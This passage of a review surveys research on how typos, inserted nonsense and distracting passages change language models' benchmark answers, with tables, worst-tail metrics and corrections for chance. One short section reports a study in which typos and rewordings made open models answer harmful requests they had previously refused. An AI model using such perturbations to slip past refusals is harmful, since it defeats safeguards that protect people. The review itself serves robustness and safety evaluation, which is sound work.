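| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two families, but the largest Qwen model did no better than the smallest. It is also unclear how much of the loss reflects a weakness in the models. In an earlier study, people checked English prompts at this typo rate and found that MulTypo had spoiled the meaning of nearly 12% of them, which alone could account for losses of this size.

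Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos do the most harm in tasks that involve reasoning or writing, and the least in language inference. With one typo per ten words, the Qwen models' accuracy on language inference hardly changed, but their accuracy on reading comprehension fell from over 50% to about 45%. Their accuracy on mathematics fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest rate, seven typos per ten words.

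Part of this ranking may come from guessing. Language inference has three possible answers, so random guessing scores about 33%, while in mathematics it scores almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues give detailed scores in four languages for one instruction-tuned Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The last column shows the loss computed after subtracting the score expected from guessing.

| Task | Score at rate 0.1 | Score at rate 0.7 | Share lost | Share lost above guessing |
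|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 55.8 | 43.2 | 23% | 56% |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 61.9 | 19% | 29% |
| Knowledge questions | 43.4 | 31.3 | 28% | 66% |
| School mathematics | 53.8 | 38.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Translation | 35.4 | 29.7 | 16% | 16% |

Measured this way, language inference was one of the worst-affected tasks, and mathematics and translation were the least affected. This result comes from one small model, so it doesn't settle whether reasoning is especially fragile, but a comparison of raw scores isn't enough to support that claim.

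Instruction tuning raised scores, but the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models. Gemma's tuned models, for example, fell from about 48% to 33% on mathematics with four typos per ten words. Tuning didn't protect the models, but it may not have made them more fragile, since a model that starts higher has more points to lose. Showing the models more solved examples before each question didn't reduce the loss either.

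The effect of typos also depended on the language. With one typo per ten words, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but gained 2.0% in English. Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently among the most robust languages, which is true for Gemma and OLMo, but the Qwen models lost more in English (5.6%) than in French, German, Russian or Arabic.

### When typos seem to help

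Small gains like Gemma's are common in these tests. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It altered 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question by adding typos, doubling letters or removing letters.

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, typos lowered every model's accuracy. The largest drop was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, Phi-4's accuracy fell by 9.8%, while two smaller models improved slightly. Two small Gemma models did better with typos than without on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, there was no clear pattern.

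Kodavali and Singh suspect that the Phi models did badly because their training text was largely synthetic or filtered and so contained few typos, but they didn't test this. The gains may be due to chance, since a weak model that mostly guesses on a hard benchmark has little accuracy to lose, and its score can rise as easily as fall. When the researchers repeated the MMLU test with different random typos, the scores had standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1.0, so a gain of one point is weak evidence of a real improvement.

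In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (a medical version of BERT) on classifying the sentiment of tweets and the type of disease described in medical abstracts. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. The noise consisted of typos, homophones (such as "heel" for "heal") and redactions (deleted words). Joshi sorted the results by the direction and size of the change.

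Of 270 results, 14% were better than the clean result, 42% were at most 5% worse, 39% were 5% to 50% worse, and 6% were more than 50% worse. These are not 270 separate experiments, because the study counts each classification test four times, once for each measure of performance, and each question-answering test three times. There were really 72 tests, 24 for each kind of noise:

| Noise | Better | Up to 5% worse | 5% to 50% worse | More than 50% worse |
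|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Redactions | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The four largest drops all came from redactions. A redaction can remove the fact a question depends on, so these drops are weak evidence of poor robustness.

One of the gains shows why testers should read the answers whose scores improve. An abstract about gallbladder cancer had the label "digestive system disease", and a model classified it as "neoplasm", meaning a tumor. When typos garbled "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to "digestive system disease" and was marked correct. Gallbladder cancer is a neoplasm, so the first answer was reasonable and the benchmark's label was too narrow. Joshi suggests that the typos hid a distraction, but they hid the most important word in the text.

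### Korean and Japanese typos

Lee and Lee tested four models on KMMLU, a set of four-option questions from Korean exams. They put typos in the questions but not in the answer options. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, averaged over five noise levels from 5% to 25%.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Wrong jamo | Missing final consonant | Repeated jamo | Missing space | Changed order |
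|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 2.4B | 41.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| EXAONE 7.8B | 47.2 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 5.8 |
| A.X Light | 49.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

At the highest noise level, the larger EXAONE model lost up to 10 points. It lost more than the smaller one on every kind of typo. In two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, missing spaces also did less harm than errors inside syllables.

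The researchers also used HRM8K, a set of Korean mathematics problems without answer options. When the order of jamo was changed, the four models lost 9% to 23% of their clean score on HRM8K and 7% to 12% on KMMLU. The losses were again larger in mathematics, but guessing alone would give 25% on KMMLU. After subtracting that 25%, the losses on KMMLU are 13% to 26%, about the same as in mathematics.

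Lee and Lee found that neither warning the model that the question might contain typos nor running a spelling corrector first helped much. Asking the model to reason step by step raised accuracy for every model and every kind of typo. However, it did not generally make the models more robust to typos, because it also raised accuracy on clean questions, often by more. With A.X Light, the accuracy gap between clean questions and those with changed jamo order grew from 3.3 to 5.0 points, and the gap also grew for two of the other three models.

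Mibayashi and Ohshima tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 four-option questions in Japanese. They applied each kind of error to about 10% of the words or characters it could affect. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions. Swapping two letters in the typed Roman spelling lowered it to 56.2%, and replacing one letter with a wrong one lowered it to 54.2%. Replacing words with others that are pronounced the same lowered it by only 0.4 points, or between one and two questions. One model correctly answered a question about Nintendo controllers in which this kind of error had changed "currently" to "original sin".

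The rest of the sentence probably made the intended word easy to guess. Typing English words in Japanese mode, or typing letters and digits in a wider form, made no difference on average. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because these two errors affect only Roman letters and digits, which many Japanese questions don't contain. On everyday common-sense questions, four of the eleven models had exactly the same accuracy with either error as without it, perhaps because the questions contained few Roman letters or digits.

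### Do broken tokens explain the losses?

The usual explanation for why typos harm performance is that they split familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, some of which are rare. *LiteToken* (2026) describes how "asssembly" can become "ass" and "sembly". Because "sembly" seldom appears in training data, a model has had little chance to learn how to process it.

*TokSuite* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It compares tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and finds that those with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos. One wrong letter breaks up a whole-word token but leaves most of the pieces unchanged if the word was already split into several.

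Unusual tokens don't always do harm, though. A tester can change how the tokenizer splits the text without changing the spelling. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters performed well on Chinese text split into single characters. If splitting alone explained the losses from typos, correctly spelt text split in unusual ways should cause similar losses.

The Korean results suggest that lost information also matters. A missing final consonant, which leaves a well-formed syllable, lowered every model's score by about two to four times as many points as a repeated jamo, which leaves a stray letter that belongs to no syllable. This happened even though the stray letter looks much stranger and shifted the models' internal vectors more. The likely reason is that a repeated jamo leaves the original syllable intact, while a missing consonant removes information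 and can produce a different word.

Broken tokens are therefore probably one cause of the losses, and missing or misleading information is another. A tester can separate these causes by comparing a misspelling such as "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with a correctly spelt "young" that has also been split in two. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) compares typos with new splits of correct text on knowledge, mathematics and programming questions.

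### Typos and refusals

Typos can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) made small changes, such as typos and rewordings, to harmful requests and sent them to several open models. The changes led models to give unsafe answers to some requests they had refused before, and to refuse others they had answered unsafely. A tester who reports only the overall refusal rate could miss this, because new refusals and new unsafe answers can cancel out.

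### Random letters before a question

Irrelevant text can have the same two-sided effect on ordinary questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long stretches of nonsense before benchmark questions and measured the effect on each question separately.

The nonsense consisted of pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters that are not English words. The researchers made ten such texts of 10,000 tokens each and sent one to the model as a separate message before the question. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using each text twice. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

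For each question i, the change is

Δᵢ = share of right answers with added text − share of right answers without it

The ordinary benchmark result is the average of these changes, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues add two measures. For N questions, instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

instability = (1/N) × ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N| )

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions with the lowest Δᵢ. If m is the number of questions in that group, rounded up to a whole number, then

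worst-tail degradation = −(1/m) × (sum of the m lowest values of Δᵢ)

An invented example with four questions shows how the three measures differ:

| Question | Right without added text | Right with added text | Δᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 | +0.10 |

The model gives 52 right answers out of 80 in both conditions, so its accuracy stays at 65% and the average change is zero. Instability is (0 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.30. Ten percent of four questions rounds up to one, so worst-tail degradation is the 0.60 loss on question 2. Someone who asks question 2 will now usually get a wrong answer, even though the benchmark score hasn't changed.

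### Correcting for chance

Both new measures would be above zero even if the added text had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly with or without the added text. With 20 answers per condition, the two shares of correct answers will differ by about 0.13 on average by chance. Among many such questions, the 10% with the largest apparent losses would show an average loss of about 0.28.

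To correct for this, the researchers simulated experiments in which the added text could not matter. For each question, a program drew both the "clean" and the "noisy" answers at random from the 20 real clean answers and computed the two measures, repeating this 1,000 times. The averages estimate how much instability and degradation chance alone would produce, and the researchers subtracted them from the observed values. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5's observed worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points, and subtracting the estimated 10.6 points due to chance left 10.0.

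This correction seems to subtract too much when the text does have an effect. Instability can't be smaller than the size of the average change, but after the correction OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an instability of 1.2 on GPQA and an average change of −2.1. Zhang and colleagues caution that the corrected figures are not unbiased estimates.

They also checked the losses on the worst questions in another way, using half of the answers to choose those questions and the other half to measure the loss. If a question's scores were low only by chance in the first half, they should recover in the second. The losses remained, and in 31 of 32 cases they were larger than the corrected figures, so the corrected figures are probably somewhat too low.

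### What the nonsense changed

The table gives the corrected results for GPQA, in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5 | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
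| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its worst-tail degradation reached 12.2 points. Mistral Large 3's average changed by at most 3.6 points, but its worst-tail degradation reached 53.2 points on GPQA, meaning that random letters lowered its chance of a right answer by that much on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. This tenth contains only 19 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the model's worst-tail degradation was also about 50 points on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, which had 500 questions each.

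Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better on average with random letters added than without them, although the letters contain no information about science. It still lost 21.5 points in its worst tail. GPT-4.1 seemed stable on Humanity's Last Exam, where its accuracy on clean text was only 3.8% and so could not fall by much.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes, and on SimpleQA, 96% were wrong facts.

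Different models had trouble with different questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. If two models' worst tails each contain 50 questions, they share about eight, compared with five by chance. Random variation can't explain the lack of correlation, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. When the researchers split a model's answers into two halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87. A list of one model's fragile questions is therefore of little use for testing another model.

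The added text was no more likely to change answers to ambiguous questions than answers to clear ones. It was somewhat more likely to change answers to questions that GPT-5.4 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong without it (a correlation of 0.21), though this inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would get better or worse. A tester who has already rerun the clean inputs can use those runs to find the questions most worth checking.

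### Length, type of text and reasoning

Even ten tokens of nonsense changed some answers. Longer insertions generally had a larger effect, but GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation stopped growing after 100 tokens, while GPT-5.4's kept growing up to 10,000. Which answers changed also depended on the length. For GPT-5.4, the changes at 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those at 100 tokens but only 0.08 with those at 10,000. A test with short insertions may miss the questions a model fails after long ones.

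Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions. All three changed some answers. The conversation made the answers least stable, perhaps because it looked most like the task.

Letting the model reason before answering helped. GPT-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from none to low, and its clean accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 81.2% to 87.9%. Raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst-tail degradation further. GPT-4.1 has no such setting, but when it wrote out its reasoning, its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro, though only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. Reasoning lets a model catch arithmetic slips but probably helps it less with recalling facts.

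Training a model to follow instructions can improve its benchmark score while making its answers less stable. In a version of the test with smaller models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 12B was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the base model, but its worst-tail degradation was also larger, at 40.7 points compared with 24.5.

### Passages that resemble an answer

Pseudo-words have the advantage that they can't contain a plausible wrong answer. Real documents can, and this does more damage to average accuracy.

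Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, studied systems that search for relevant passages and give them to a language model along with the question. To measure how distracting an irrelevant passage is, they gave a model only that passage and the question, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The score is

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model writes "NO-RESPONSE"

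A passage that scores above 0.8 counts as hard, and one that scores below 0.2 counts as weak. The researchers then gave seven models a passage that contained the answer, either alone or with a distracting passage. The table shows accuracy for four of the models.

| Model | Correct passage only | With a weak distracting passage | With a hard distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
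| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 |

A hard passage lowered the scores of all seven models by about 6 to 11 points. In one case, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to the hard passage, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but Falcon 3 3B still gave that film as its answer.

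Unlike the nonsense, a passage that distracted one model tended to distract others too. The correlation between models was strong, so testers can build a set of hard passages once and use it on many models. The difference makes sense if a plausible wrong answer misleads most models, while random letters slightly change each model's calculations in a different way. Amiraz and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. A better search program may therefore find more useful passages, but the irrelevant ones it returns may do more harm.

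The amount of distracting text matters as well. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) introduces GSM-DC, a set of artificial mathematics problems in which the researchers control the number of irrelevant statements and the number of reasoning steps. The error rate roughly follows a power law:

error ≈ c × mᵏ

Here m is the number of irrelevant statements, c is a constant, and k is larger for problems that need more steps. Doubling the number of irrelevant statements multiplies the error rate by about 1.4 if k is 0.5, and by 2 if k is 1. The irrelevant statements led models to choose the wrong steps and to make more arithmetic mistakes.

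A program can make distractions even more harmful by searching for text that fools a particular model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adaptive Distraction* without changing the questions or the correct answers, and performance on four benchmarks fell by more than 45% on average. The result shows how badly a model can do in the worst case, but not how often ordinary irrelevant text will mislead it.

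### From questions to summaries

The figures for typos in exam questions probably overstate how much typos damage a summary's main points. A typo in a short question may destroy the only word that identifies the topic, while a long document usually mentions its topic many times. The figures may be a better guide to how typos affect names, doses and dates that appear only once.

With irrelevant text, the difference may go the other way. In the tests with pseudo-words, the nonsense and the question were separate messages, so the question was easy to identify. When a tester inserts text into a document, the model has to separate it from the text that belongs there. A row of random letters should be easy to leave out, but a paragraph on a related subject may not be, because it resembles a distracting passage. In the hospital records described earlier, template text did almost no harm, while planted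 diagnoses often appeared in the summary.

Gains and losses should also cancel out in summary scores, because the cancelling comes from averaging, not the type of task. A tester can compute the change in quality for each document, using several summaries per condition, and report the average loss in the worst tenth alongside the overall average. The correction for chance is just as necessary here. The worst tenth of 30 documents is only three, so a useful estimate requires hundreds of documents.

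It is less certain how far the numbers apply to newer models. Most of the typo tests used models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The nonsense tests covered stronger models, but mostly with reasoning switched off, and reasoning reduced the effect considerably. Progress between versions was uneven. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, worst-tail degradation fell from 26.2 to 10.0 points on MMLU-Pro but rose from 7.4 to 11.0 on SimpleQA. Part of that rise may be because GPT-5.5 had more right answers to lose, since its clean accuracy on SimpleQA was 50%, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4.
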